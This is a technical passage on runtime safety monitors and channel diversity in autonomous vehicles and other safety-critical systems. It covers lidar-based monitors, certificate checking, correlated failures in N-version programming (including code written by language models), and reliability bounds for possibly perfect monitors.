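One approach is to give the monitor an easier task. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the minimum a car must detect to avoid a collision. The list leaves out the type of obstacle, because a car that stays out of the total area the obstacles occupy avoids them all, whatever they are. Height matters only for deciding whether the car can pass underneath. The monitor can ignore anything completely hidden behind a wall, because a car that avoids the wall also avoids what is behind it. The list sets a strict limit on overestimating distances, because an overestimate can cause a crash, while an underestimate only makes the car slower or less comfortable. The monitor then needs only a distance for each obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

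The accident record led the team to concentrate on whether an obstacle was present. They found investigation reports for four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three, the car had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and so ignored the person's presence.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) turns the list into a working monitor, in a design that the team also calls Synergistic Redundancy. It runs a geometric program called Depth Clustering beside the ordinary driving software:

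1. Depth Clustering separates lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles, and groups the latter into objects.
2. The monitor compares these objects with the ones that the neural network has detected.
3. If the network has missed an object, the monitor calculates whether the car could hit it before coming to a stop.
4. If it could, the monitor brakes. If not, it only informs the driving software.

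Engineers can state in advance what Depth Clustering will detect. Lidar beams spread out with distance, so a small object far away can fit between two of them. For the lidar in the team's tests, the program always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x, both in metres, if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034.

The back of a saloon car is about 0.75 metres high, which gives a guaranteed range of 21.2 metres. An approaching car must be able to stop within that range. With braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and a margin of 0.1 metres, its highest safe speed is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). If a safety rule also required the car to stop for a box 0.3 metres high, the guaranteed range would shrink to 9 metres and the speed limit to 11.5 m/s (41 km/h). No comparable formula exists for calculating these limits for a neural network.

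Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The car approached a stationary vehicle at eight speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and from ten distances between 10 and 100 metres, with ten repetitions of each combination. In one version, the team made the monitor treat the obstacle as if the network had missed it. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the results were the same as for a car that braked fully from the first moment. Some collisions were still unavoidable because the car started too close. At 15 m/s, for example, it needs 15 metres to stop, so braking could not prevent a collision from 10 metres away. Above 17.71 m/s the guarantee no longer applied, but the car still stopped safely in some runs, partly because the lidar often detects obstacles beyond the guaranteed range and partly because false alarms had already slowed the car.

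The speed limit assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the worst-case times the team measured for detection and fault handling add up to 48. Using the longer delay lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s. A larger gap is that the simulations, which tested the response to a missed obstacle, give no estimate of how often Apollo misses one or how often the monitor brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

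The guarantee also requires an obstacle to be wider than the gap between neighbouring beams and far enough away for the roof lidar to cover it. With the lidar on Waymo's research cars, that means more than 6.7 metres away, so detecting closer obstacles requires extra sensors. Every beam must return from the first solid thing it meets, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who feeds false reflections to the lidar. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the method to air taxis, with similar conditions on range and obstacle size.

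Fog violates the condition about returning beams because it absorbs and scatters the light. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the lidar's range shrinks to a tenth in haze and to a hundredth in dense fog. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so they suggest cutting the speed limit to about a third in haze and to a tenth in fog. Ice would lower the limit further. If the fog is too dense even for the reduced speed, the monitor signals the driving software to find a safe place to stop.

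This monitor checks whether the controller has detected an obstacle, not how it plans to respond. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the controller misses it, the monitor brakes. Once the controller detects the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Bansal and colleagues designed it this way because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the monitor cannot compare the two. It therefore offers no protection if the controller detects a lorry and still drives into it.

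### Evidence from the controller

In certified control, an architecture that Jackson and colleagues propose, the controller handles the difficult perception but must justify each action it proposes. It submits a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action is safe, and a small monitor checks them. The sensor cryptographically signs its readings, so the controller can choose which ones to submit but cannot invent any.

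Their main example is a car that wants to continue straight ahead in falling snow:

1. The lidar scans the road and signs its points.
2. The controller looks for points with few neighbours, which probably come from snowflakes, and discards them.
3. It arranges the remaining points in horizontal rows and sends them to the monitor with the proposed action.
4. The monitor checks that every point is at least a full stopping distance away.
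5. It checks that the rows reach from one side of the lane to the other, and from top to bottom.
6. It checks that no gap between neighbouring points or rows exceeds a fixed limit.
7. If all the checks succeed, the car continues. Otherwise the monitor blocks the action.

Each lidar point is physical evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the place where the beam hit something. To extend this to the whole lane, suppose that neighbouring points in a row across it are at most δ apart, and that the outermost points are at most δ from its edges. Then any stretch of the lane wider than δ contains at least one point. An obstacle wider than δ would have blocked the beam to that point, and the lidar would have reported a shorter distance. The same reasoning applies vertically, so no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance.

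Checking takes less computation than solving because the monitor only compares numbers with fixed limits and doesn't have to identify snow. To find the snowflakes, the controller searches the whole scan and compares each point with its neighbours, and a better controller might use a neural network. If the controller discards too many points, it leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. If it discards too few, a snowflake close to the car fails the distance check. Both mistakes stop the car unnecessarily, but they don't hide a large obstacle.

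The monitor has 32 lines of code, and Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code meets the specification. The controller's part has 2,162 lines, almost 70 times as many. That ratio somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because all but 98 of those lines belong to general-purpose libraries. But the monitor does not depend on those libraries, and a controller with a neural network would increase the ratio.

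Some claims have no evidence that is easy to check. Jackson and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a program that finds no way to match two networks of points has no short proof that no match exists. On the road, a lidar can show that a lane is empty now, but no set of readings can prove that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there.

#### What the checker accepted and rejected

The team tested the certificate on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road behind the confetti was clear. The team then altered the controller to discard points from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, and the monitor rejected the certificate. This system did not yet include the signatures, but in a separate timing test a computer signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

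Lane markings were harder to check. A certificate for them contains a camera image and the lane lines the controller reported. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright edges in the image. The team ran this check on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The monitor caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a real car.

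Jackson and colleagues also examined a published image from a Tesla that had almost hit a concrete barrier, apparently because its software had mistaken a band of reflected sunlight for a lane line. Their geometric check rejected those lines. To catch false lines that look plausible, they added lidar points to the certificate and required the lines to lie on the ground. In a test with the model car, they raised one of two strips of tape onto a platform so that the pair still looked like a lane to the camera, and the monitor rejected the pair. However, the controller calculated where the ground was, and nothing checked that calculation.

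The experiments and the analysis of Jackson and colleagues reveal errors in both directions:

| Situation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A tall, thin pole or a horizontal parking barrier | Wrongly accepts | The object fits between lidar points |
| A paper bag on the road | Wrongly rejects | It leaves the same gap as a rock |
| A faded lane line, or one hidden by queuing cars | Wrongly rejects | The image contains too little evidence |
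| A clear road, but a fault in the controller's certificate | Wrongly rejects | The monitor has no other source of evidence |

The permitted gap determines how serious wrong acceptances are. In an earlier version of the work, Jackson and colleagues describe a setting that rules out obstacles 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that distance, the check can rule out a car in the lane but not a motorcycle. A smaller gap would let it rule out narrower obstacles, but certificates would be larger and checks slower, and the lidar's resolution limits how small the gap can be.

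These were demonstrations on a few scenes, without error rates. The method also assumes that a controller can justify its actions, which an end-to-end controller may be unable to do. A separate program could perhaps assemble the lidar certificate for it, since the evidence consists of sensor readings, not the controller's reasoning. A faulty lidar would still give wrong data to both the controller and the monitor. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the monitor its own sensor and having the controller send it only the directions in which to look.

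### Learned monitors and shared inputs

Neither a geometric program nor a lidar certificate can judge whether a cyclist is about to turn. A learned monitor might, and its designers could then measure how often it errs instead of proving that it never does. For example, if it accepted the dangerous command in 60 of 2,000 recorded hazards, they would estimate an error rate of 3%. That estimate would apply only to hazards similar to the recorded ones.

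A monitor can be wrong more often than its confidence levels suggest. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), considers a monitor that estimates 13 quantities, each with a 95% confidence interval. If the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct only 51% of the time. For 95% confidence in all of them together, the intervals would have to be about one and a half times as wide. Error rates can also rise if the controller can keep submitting new proposals after a rejection.

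Wan and colleagues recommend using statistics only to estimate the state of the world. The monitor calculates a set of states that contains the true one with a known probability, and allows only actions that are safe in every state in the set. If the set includes both an empty road and a lorry 40 metres ahead, the monitor allows only speeds from which the car can stop within 40 metres.

Even a monitor with a low error rate is of little use if it fails in the same cases as the controller, which is likely when the two share information. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys learned models that predict the consequences of actions. It identifies shared internal representations and training data as sources of common-cause failure, and argues that a model used to judge a controller is good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that controller. In one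 of the paper's hypothetical examples, a robot's internal state loses track of an obstacle that has gone out of view, so the robot predicts a clear path. A monitor that reads the same internal state would predict a clear path too.

Sharing a camera stream is less risky than sharing an internal state, because a second network may find a lorry in pixels that the first misread. But if glare has erased the lorry from the image, no network can recover it. A shared map causes a similar problem when it shows an open road where there is now a wall. Even with separate cameras, two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail on an overturned lorry if those recordings don't include one.

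### What no monitor can do with poor data

Sometimes the data do not contain the answer. Wan and colleagues prove a limit for this case that applies to every monitor, whether learned or written by hand. In thick fog, suppose that the road ahead is either clear or blocked by a lorry, and that the controller wants to continue at its present speed. This is safe on the clear road and unsafe if the lorry is there. The limit is

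α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here α is the tolerated risk, the highest acceptable probability that the monitor lets the car continue when the lorry is there. The lost usefulness, β, is the probability that the monitor holds the car back when the road is clear. The distinguishability, δ, measures how much the sensor data differ between the two situations. It is 0 if the data follow the same distribution in both and 1 if no data could occur in both. This measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any one event in the data.

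To see why, suppose that α is 0.05 and δ is 0.3. If the lorry is there, the monitor lets the car continue at most 5% of the time. The monitor's decision depends only on its data and perhaps on randomness, so the probability of letting the car continue can differ by at most 0.3 between the two situations. On the clear road, the monitor therefore lets the car continue at most 35% of the time and holds it back unnecessarily at least 65% of the time. A better algorithm cannot improve on this, because the argument assumes nothing else about how the monitor decides.

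Both probabilities are conditional on the situation. A tolerated risk of 0.05 does not mean a crash on 5% of foggy drives, since most foggy roads have no lorry across them. A company could accept a much higher α for a very rare hazard and still have few crashes, but its monitor would give little protection when that hazard occurred.

Waiting for more data can help if each reading contains some information. In a standard model with random sensor noise, Wan and colleagues show that the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings. If one reading allows a δ of at most 0.05, then 36 readings allow at most 0.3. But if a parked van hides the place where a child may be standing, and no sensor can detect anything behind it, δ is 0 however many readings the car takes. A monitor that tolerates a 5% risk can then let the car keep its speed past an empty pavement at most 5% of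 the time.

Cars can still drive in fog or past parked vans, because the limit applies only to actions that are safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. A car that slows down until it can stop within the distance it can see is safe whether or not the lorry is there, and the speed limits that Bansal and colleagues propose for fog work this way. Designers can also rule out the dangerous situation in advance, such as by fencing off a track. If neither is possible, the monitor has to hand over to the fallback.

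The same limit explains why the lidar certificate cannot tell the paper bag from the rock. If both leave the same gap in the points, δ is 0 for a monitor that has only those points, so the monitor must either stop the vehicle for both or let it drive into both. Adding a radar could raise δ, because paper reflects radio waves much more weakly than rock.

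## How much safety does a second, simpler channel add?

Suppose a learned controller fails to brake for one obstacle in 1,000, and a separate monitor also misses one in 1,000. If the monitor is no more likely than usual to miss the obstacles that the controller misses, the car can be expected to hit one obstacle in a million, the product of the two rates. If fog causes both to fail, the car may hit many more. In the worst case, the monitor misses every obstacle that the controller misses, and the car hits one in 1,000, as it would without a monitor.

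Reliability engineers discuss this problem in terms of channels and demands. A channel is one of two or more systems that can each do the same safety job, and a demand is an occasion when one of them has to do it. In the example, the controller and the monitor are channels, and every obstacle is a demand.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known evidence that channels fail together comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The argument that this method gives very high reliability assumes that separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

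Students wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor, a decision that involved 15 mostly geometrical conditions. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

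Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the versions. If they fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that two or more versions fail on the same test is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. If the versions failed independently at the measured rates, we would expect about 126 such tests in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight versions failed at once. The excess is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

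Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not always at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. But sharing a mistake was neither necessary nor sufficient for versions to fail together. The cosine mistake made two or more versions fail on the same test only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, also found versions that failed together because of apparently different mistakes. Some special inputs were difficult to handle in several parts of the program, so programmers who made mistakes in different places could still fail on the same input.

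#### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and three of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked without a disciplined method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a task with a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited their own six-version experiment, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

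In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms, which reduces diversity. They also objected to counting identical faults, because voting depends on whether versions fail on the same input, which the UCLA group had not tested. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had repeated the analysis on 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to UCLA's, and had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

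The NASA result resolves most of the complaint about method, but both experiments used students and small programs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, which suggests that inexperience raised the number of failures in 1986. But lower error rates don't show that experienced programmers fail independently. An Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with none.

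Adding versions reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The table in their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for votes among three, an improvement of about 17 times. If the versions had failed independently, the individual rates imply that the vote would have failed about once in a million tests. The actual failure rate was roughly 40 times higher.

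### Why channels fail on the same demands

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee published a mathematical explanation, which Littlewood and Miller generalised in 1989. It starts from the observation that some demands are harder than others. Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a channel developed by method A fails on demand x, and let θ_B(x) be the same for method B. Averaged over all demands, these give the two failure probabilities P_A and P_B. If the developments are separate, both channels fail on demand x with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging that product gives

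P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive if demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose that 1% of obstacles appear in fog, that the controller and the monitor each miss 10% of those, independently of each other, and that neither misses anything in clear air. Each then misses one obstacle in 1,000 overall. Both miss 1% of the obstacles in fog, or one in 10,000 overall. Even so, this joint failure rate is 100 times the product of their overall failure rates, and the covariance between their failures accounts for almost all of it.

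If the monitor had trouble only in tunnels instead of fog, the two channels would never fail together, although each would still miss one obstacle in 1,000. A monitor with different weaknesses can therefore add more safety than one with a lower failure rate. Engineers can measure each channel's failure rate separately, but the covariance is hard to measure because they have to observe joint failures, which are extremely rare in a good system.

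### Do trained models fail together?

Language models have made the 1986 experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models, each of which wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

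Most of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains them. Programs written by different models in different languages contained this mistake, and many pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

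Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting could not help where two of the three programs shared the circle mistake. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, including every accepted program from OpenAI's Codex. Ron and colleagues used only one specification, and they list shared training data as a possible confounder.

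A broader test by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), reported in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, supports the same conclusion. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from the same model, voting produced 24% of the expected gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

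The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, than on ordinary tests. Part of this increase may come from the measure, which can reach higher values with more tests, because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones. Even so, the failures were not more independent on unusual inputs, where a backup would be most useful.

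Trained models also make the same errors when they answer questions directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases in which two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong. With three wrong answers to choose from, random errors would match a third of the time. The models agreed more often than that, and two related models from Meta agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. The latter finding conflicts with the results of Nogueira and colleagues, whose stronger models had less in common with the others. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it remains unclear whether better models share fewer errors.

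The choice of second channel matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the comparisons in which at least one of them is wrong. In four example pairs answering difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%.

These studies tested programs and language models, so their numbers don't apply to networks that drive cars. The mechanism probably does, since driving networks can also share training data and perform poorly on the same scenes. A developer using one trained network to check another would have to measure how often the two fail together.

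### A channel that may have no faults

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to avoid the covariance when one channel is very simple. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, including extensive self-tests. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so it was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. It is simple enough that an engineer might claim its design contains no dangerous fault.

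A regulator would not accept that claim as certain but might accept it as probable, so Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel will never suffer a safety-critical failure, however long it operates. They set aside random hardware breakdowns, which engineers understand better than design faults.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

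1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so both can fail only if the simple channel is imperfect.
3. The probability that both fail is therefore at most the probability that the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
4. Imperfection is a property of the design and is the same on every demand. Knowing that the simple channel has a fault somewhere tells us nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on this demand. The two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

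The result is

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it counts an imperfect simple channel as failing whenever the complex one does.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain the independence with two urns. One contains all possible demands, with black balls for those on which the complex channel fails. The other contains all the programs that the simple channel's developers might have produced, with black balls for the faulty ones. A draw from one urn does not affect a draw from the other. With two complex channels, however, whether each one fails depends on the same draw from the urn of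 demands, so a hard demand can make both fail.

The failure rate of one demand in 100,000 is an average over all the programs that the developers might have written. With 99% probability, the simple channel is perfect and the system never fails in this way. With 1% probability, it has a fault, and the system may fail on as many as one demand in 1,000. If a manufacturer installs the same monitor in 10,000 cars, any fault in it is in every car.

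#### Where the probability of imperfection comes from

A low value for p_B needs strong evidence, such as a formal proof and tests with no failures. One failure disproves perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the channel must then be replaced entirely. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

Testing alone gives weak support. In the worst case that Zhao and colleagues consider, even an infinite number of successful tests does not increase confidence in perfection, because the program might instead have a fault that almost never shows. They therefore suggest a weaker claim, that the channel is quasi-perfect, which means that its failure probability is below some tiny number ε. If p_B is now the probability that the channel is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

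P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

The paper's example is a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years. For 99% confidence that the channel never fails in that time, ε has to be about 10⁻⁴. With p_A and p_B as before, the bound is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about ten times the bound for a possibly perfect channel. The weaker claim is easier to support with tests, but it helps only if ε is very small.

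Using a neural network as the monitor does not lower the bound given by the original formula. If tests have shown that the network errs in 3% of cases, it is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound equals the failure rate of the complex channel. The network may still prevent many accidents, but its designers have to account for the covariance again.

### The bound for a monitored controller

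A reactor protection system acts only on rare demands, but a car's controller runs continuously. For continuous operation, Littlewood and Rushby measure failures per hour instead of per demand. Let F be the rate at which the controller violates a safety requirement, and P the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it would miss some violation. A dangerous failure requires a violation that the monitor misses, and only an imperfect monitor can miss one. By the same argument as before, the rate of dangerous failures is at most F × P.

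This leaves out anything that the controller and the monitor share, such as a sensor. Littlewood and Rushby put failures of shared mechanisms into a separate term, M:

failure rate ≤ M + F × P.

If the controller alone fails once in 10,000 hours, F is 10⁻⁴, and the bound depends on the other two terms as follows:

| Shared mechanisms, M (per hour) | Probability that the monitor is imperfect, P | Bound on failures per hour |
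|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

When shared failures are rare, a modest monitor cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 90, from once in 10,000 hours to once in about 900,000. When they are more frequent, with M at 10⁻⁵, the bound is about once in 100,000 hours. Making the monitor 100 times more trustworthy hardly changes that bound, so the money would be better spent on a separate sensor. The monitor also adds false alarms, for which Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound of the same form.

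Aviation guidelines already reflect this reasoning. Littlewood and Rushby report that the guidelines allow a system that needs level A, the highest assurance level, to consist of a main channel developed to the less demanding level C and a monitor developed to level A.

#### How large is M in a car?

Littlewood and Rushby expect good design to keep M small. This is harder on the road than it sounds, because adding different kinds of sensor removes only some of the shared causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence a reasonable assumption when, for example, direct sunlight blinds a camera, since a radar can still measure distances. It is a poor assumption for faults in the software that handles all the sensor data, such as delays and frozen frames. Calibration errors are also a problem because they shift the apparent positions of objects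 while every sensor appears healthy.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can also fail on the same object. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a stationary obstacle, which both radar and lidar may miss because their algorithms sometimes have difficulty distinguishing static objects from the background. The condition that causes a failure can also impair the fallback. A car that loses steering control on a slippery road may be unable to brake quickly enough on the same surface.

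A monitor can also come to share causes of failure with the learned software when its designers try to make it smarter. *Perception Simplex*, the lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues, ignores lanes, so it cannot tell whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane or the next one. A successor, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), takes lane information from the learned software. The designers can then no longer assume that the monitor is free of faults, and their proof preserves the original safety guarantee only under an independence condition. Lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's outputs, but they use the same sensor data.

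### When beliefs about the channels are linked

The multiplication rule holds when p_A and p_B are known. In practice an assessor has only estimates, and these may be linked even though the events are independent.

For example, an assessor may be 90% sure that the developers of both channels understood the requirements. If they did, she puts p_A at 10⁻⁴ and p_B at 10⁻³. If they didn't, she puts them at 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Her average estimates are about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.1 × 10⁻², and their product is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of the product is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than eight times as high, because p_A and p_B are both high in the same case.

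Littlewood and Rushby represent all such doubts with one number, C, the probability that some shared fault, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes both channels useless. For two channels like those at Sizewell B, the approximate bound becomes C + P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failures. With 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for the channels, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both channels improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

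C may not account for every link between the estimates. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the difficulty of particular demands should not affect belief in the simple channel's perfection, since a proof covers easy and hard cases alike. Zhao and colleagues are less sure, because an assessor who sees the complex channel fail may conclude that the whole problem is difficult and so lose some confidence in the simple channel.

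Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid the question by using confidence levels. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, however her beliefs are linked. Her doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%. But this method puts no limit on the system's failure probability in the remaining 15% of cases.

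### Perfect with respect to what?

A monitor can be perfect only with respect to the property it checks. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. As Littlewood and Rushby recount, the aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge of the pumps. A fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps.

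A separate device monitored the fuel level and could warn of low fuel. But the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. A mistake in the rule for deciding whether a fuel computer was healthy disabled both the pumping and the warning. A proof that every component met its requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong. The crew declared an emergency and landed safely in Amsterdam.

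Littlewood and Rushby recommend taking the monitored property from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from a component's requirements. On the A340, a monitor could have checked whether fuel was properly distributed among the tanks. It would have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight, and they think it probably wouldn't have caused many false alarms.

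Some events have no good property to monitor. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data bus had failed, but the Airbus A300 had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays as they tried to recover. How well a property matches the real danger varies from one occasion to the next, so engineers have to estimate the mismatch as a failure rate and cannot include it in the probability of perfection.

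## Which errors do cheap checks on single components catch?

The roll-rate check that misfired on American Airlines Flight 903 only compared one number with a fixed limit. Most component checks are similarly simple, consisting of a few lines of code that examine the input or output of a single part, such as a sensor or a perception network, many times a second. Such a check catches only certain kinds of error, so its value depends on how the part tends to fail.

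### Limits on values and rates

A range limit rejects impossible values, such as a reading of 900 metres from a car's lidar that can measure only up to 200. A rate limit rejects changes that are impossibly fast. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and no oncoming vehicle exceeds 50 m/s, the distance to the vehicle ahead can shrink by at most 7 metres in a tenth of a second. If it drops from 60 metres to 20 in that time, either the reading is wrong or another car has just pulled into the gap.

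These limits catch broken wires, corrupted messages and sudden jumps. They miss readings that are plausible but wrong, such as a distance that is stuck at 60 metres or always 10% too high. Tighter limits catch more errors but also reject more extreme readings that are correct, as happened on Flight 903.

Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better plausibility limit for that aircraft. They mention a checksum as an alternative, which is a number that the sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that the message changed on the way. A checksum tests the data bus directly, so a violent roll cannot set it off. However, it doesn't catch errors that were in the data before the sender calculated it.

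### Comparing two or three sensors

If two sensors measure the same quantity, a program can subtract one reading from the other and raise an alarm when the difference stays above a threshold. This takes very little computation, but the second sensor may be expensive. The difference shows that one sensor is wrong but not which one, so the machine has to operate without the measurement. A third sensor lets the program use the middle reading, which stays within the range of the two healthy sensors' readings if only one sensor is faulty.

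Comparing sensors misses any error smaller than the threshold and any error that the sensors share. The threshold can't be very small, because working sensors in different places give slightly different readings. The same method works for a learned component if something else measures the same quantity. For example, a program can compare a perception network's distance estimates with radar readings.

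### Physical plausibility and consistency over time

Engineers can also check a reading against a different quantity using a law of motion. A car that approaches a parked lorry at 20 m/s should get 20 metres closer every second. If the perception network overestimates distances by 10%, it will report true distances of 60 and 40 metres as 66 and 44, a change of 22 metres, while the wheel sensors show that the car travelled only 20. The check needs no second distance sensor, but it misses a constant error of 5 metres because the change is still 20. It also depends on knowing that the lorry is parked, since a lorry reversing towards the car at 2 m/s would produce the same readings.

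Another check compares successive outputs of the same component. Solid objects do not vanish, so if the network detects a lorry in two camera frames, nothing in the third and a lorry again in the fourth, it probably missed the lorry in the third. The check matches objects by position from frame to frame, which takes little computation and needs no human-labelled images. It could also flag an object whose classification keeps changing, as happened before the fatal pedestrian collision that Bansal and colleagues cite.

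A consistency check cannot catch an object that the network never detects. A network that has not learned to recognise overturned lorries may miss the same one in every frame, and its output will still be consistent. The check can also raise false alarms when a lorry disappears from view behind another vehicle.

### Written assertions

An assertion is a written rule that a component's behaviour must never break. The idea predates its use on neural networks. *RV-ECU* (Daian, Manja and colleagues, 2016) describes a prototype that turns such rules into monitoring code for the data network inside a car. One rule is that a door may open only if nobody has locked it since it was last unlocked. An expert writes the rule in formal logic and adds a response if the rule is broken, such as closing the door. A compiler then produces the code and a mathematical proof that the code implements the rule.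 Other software can check this proof.

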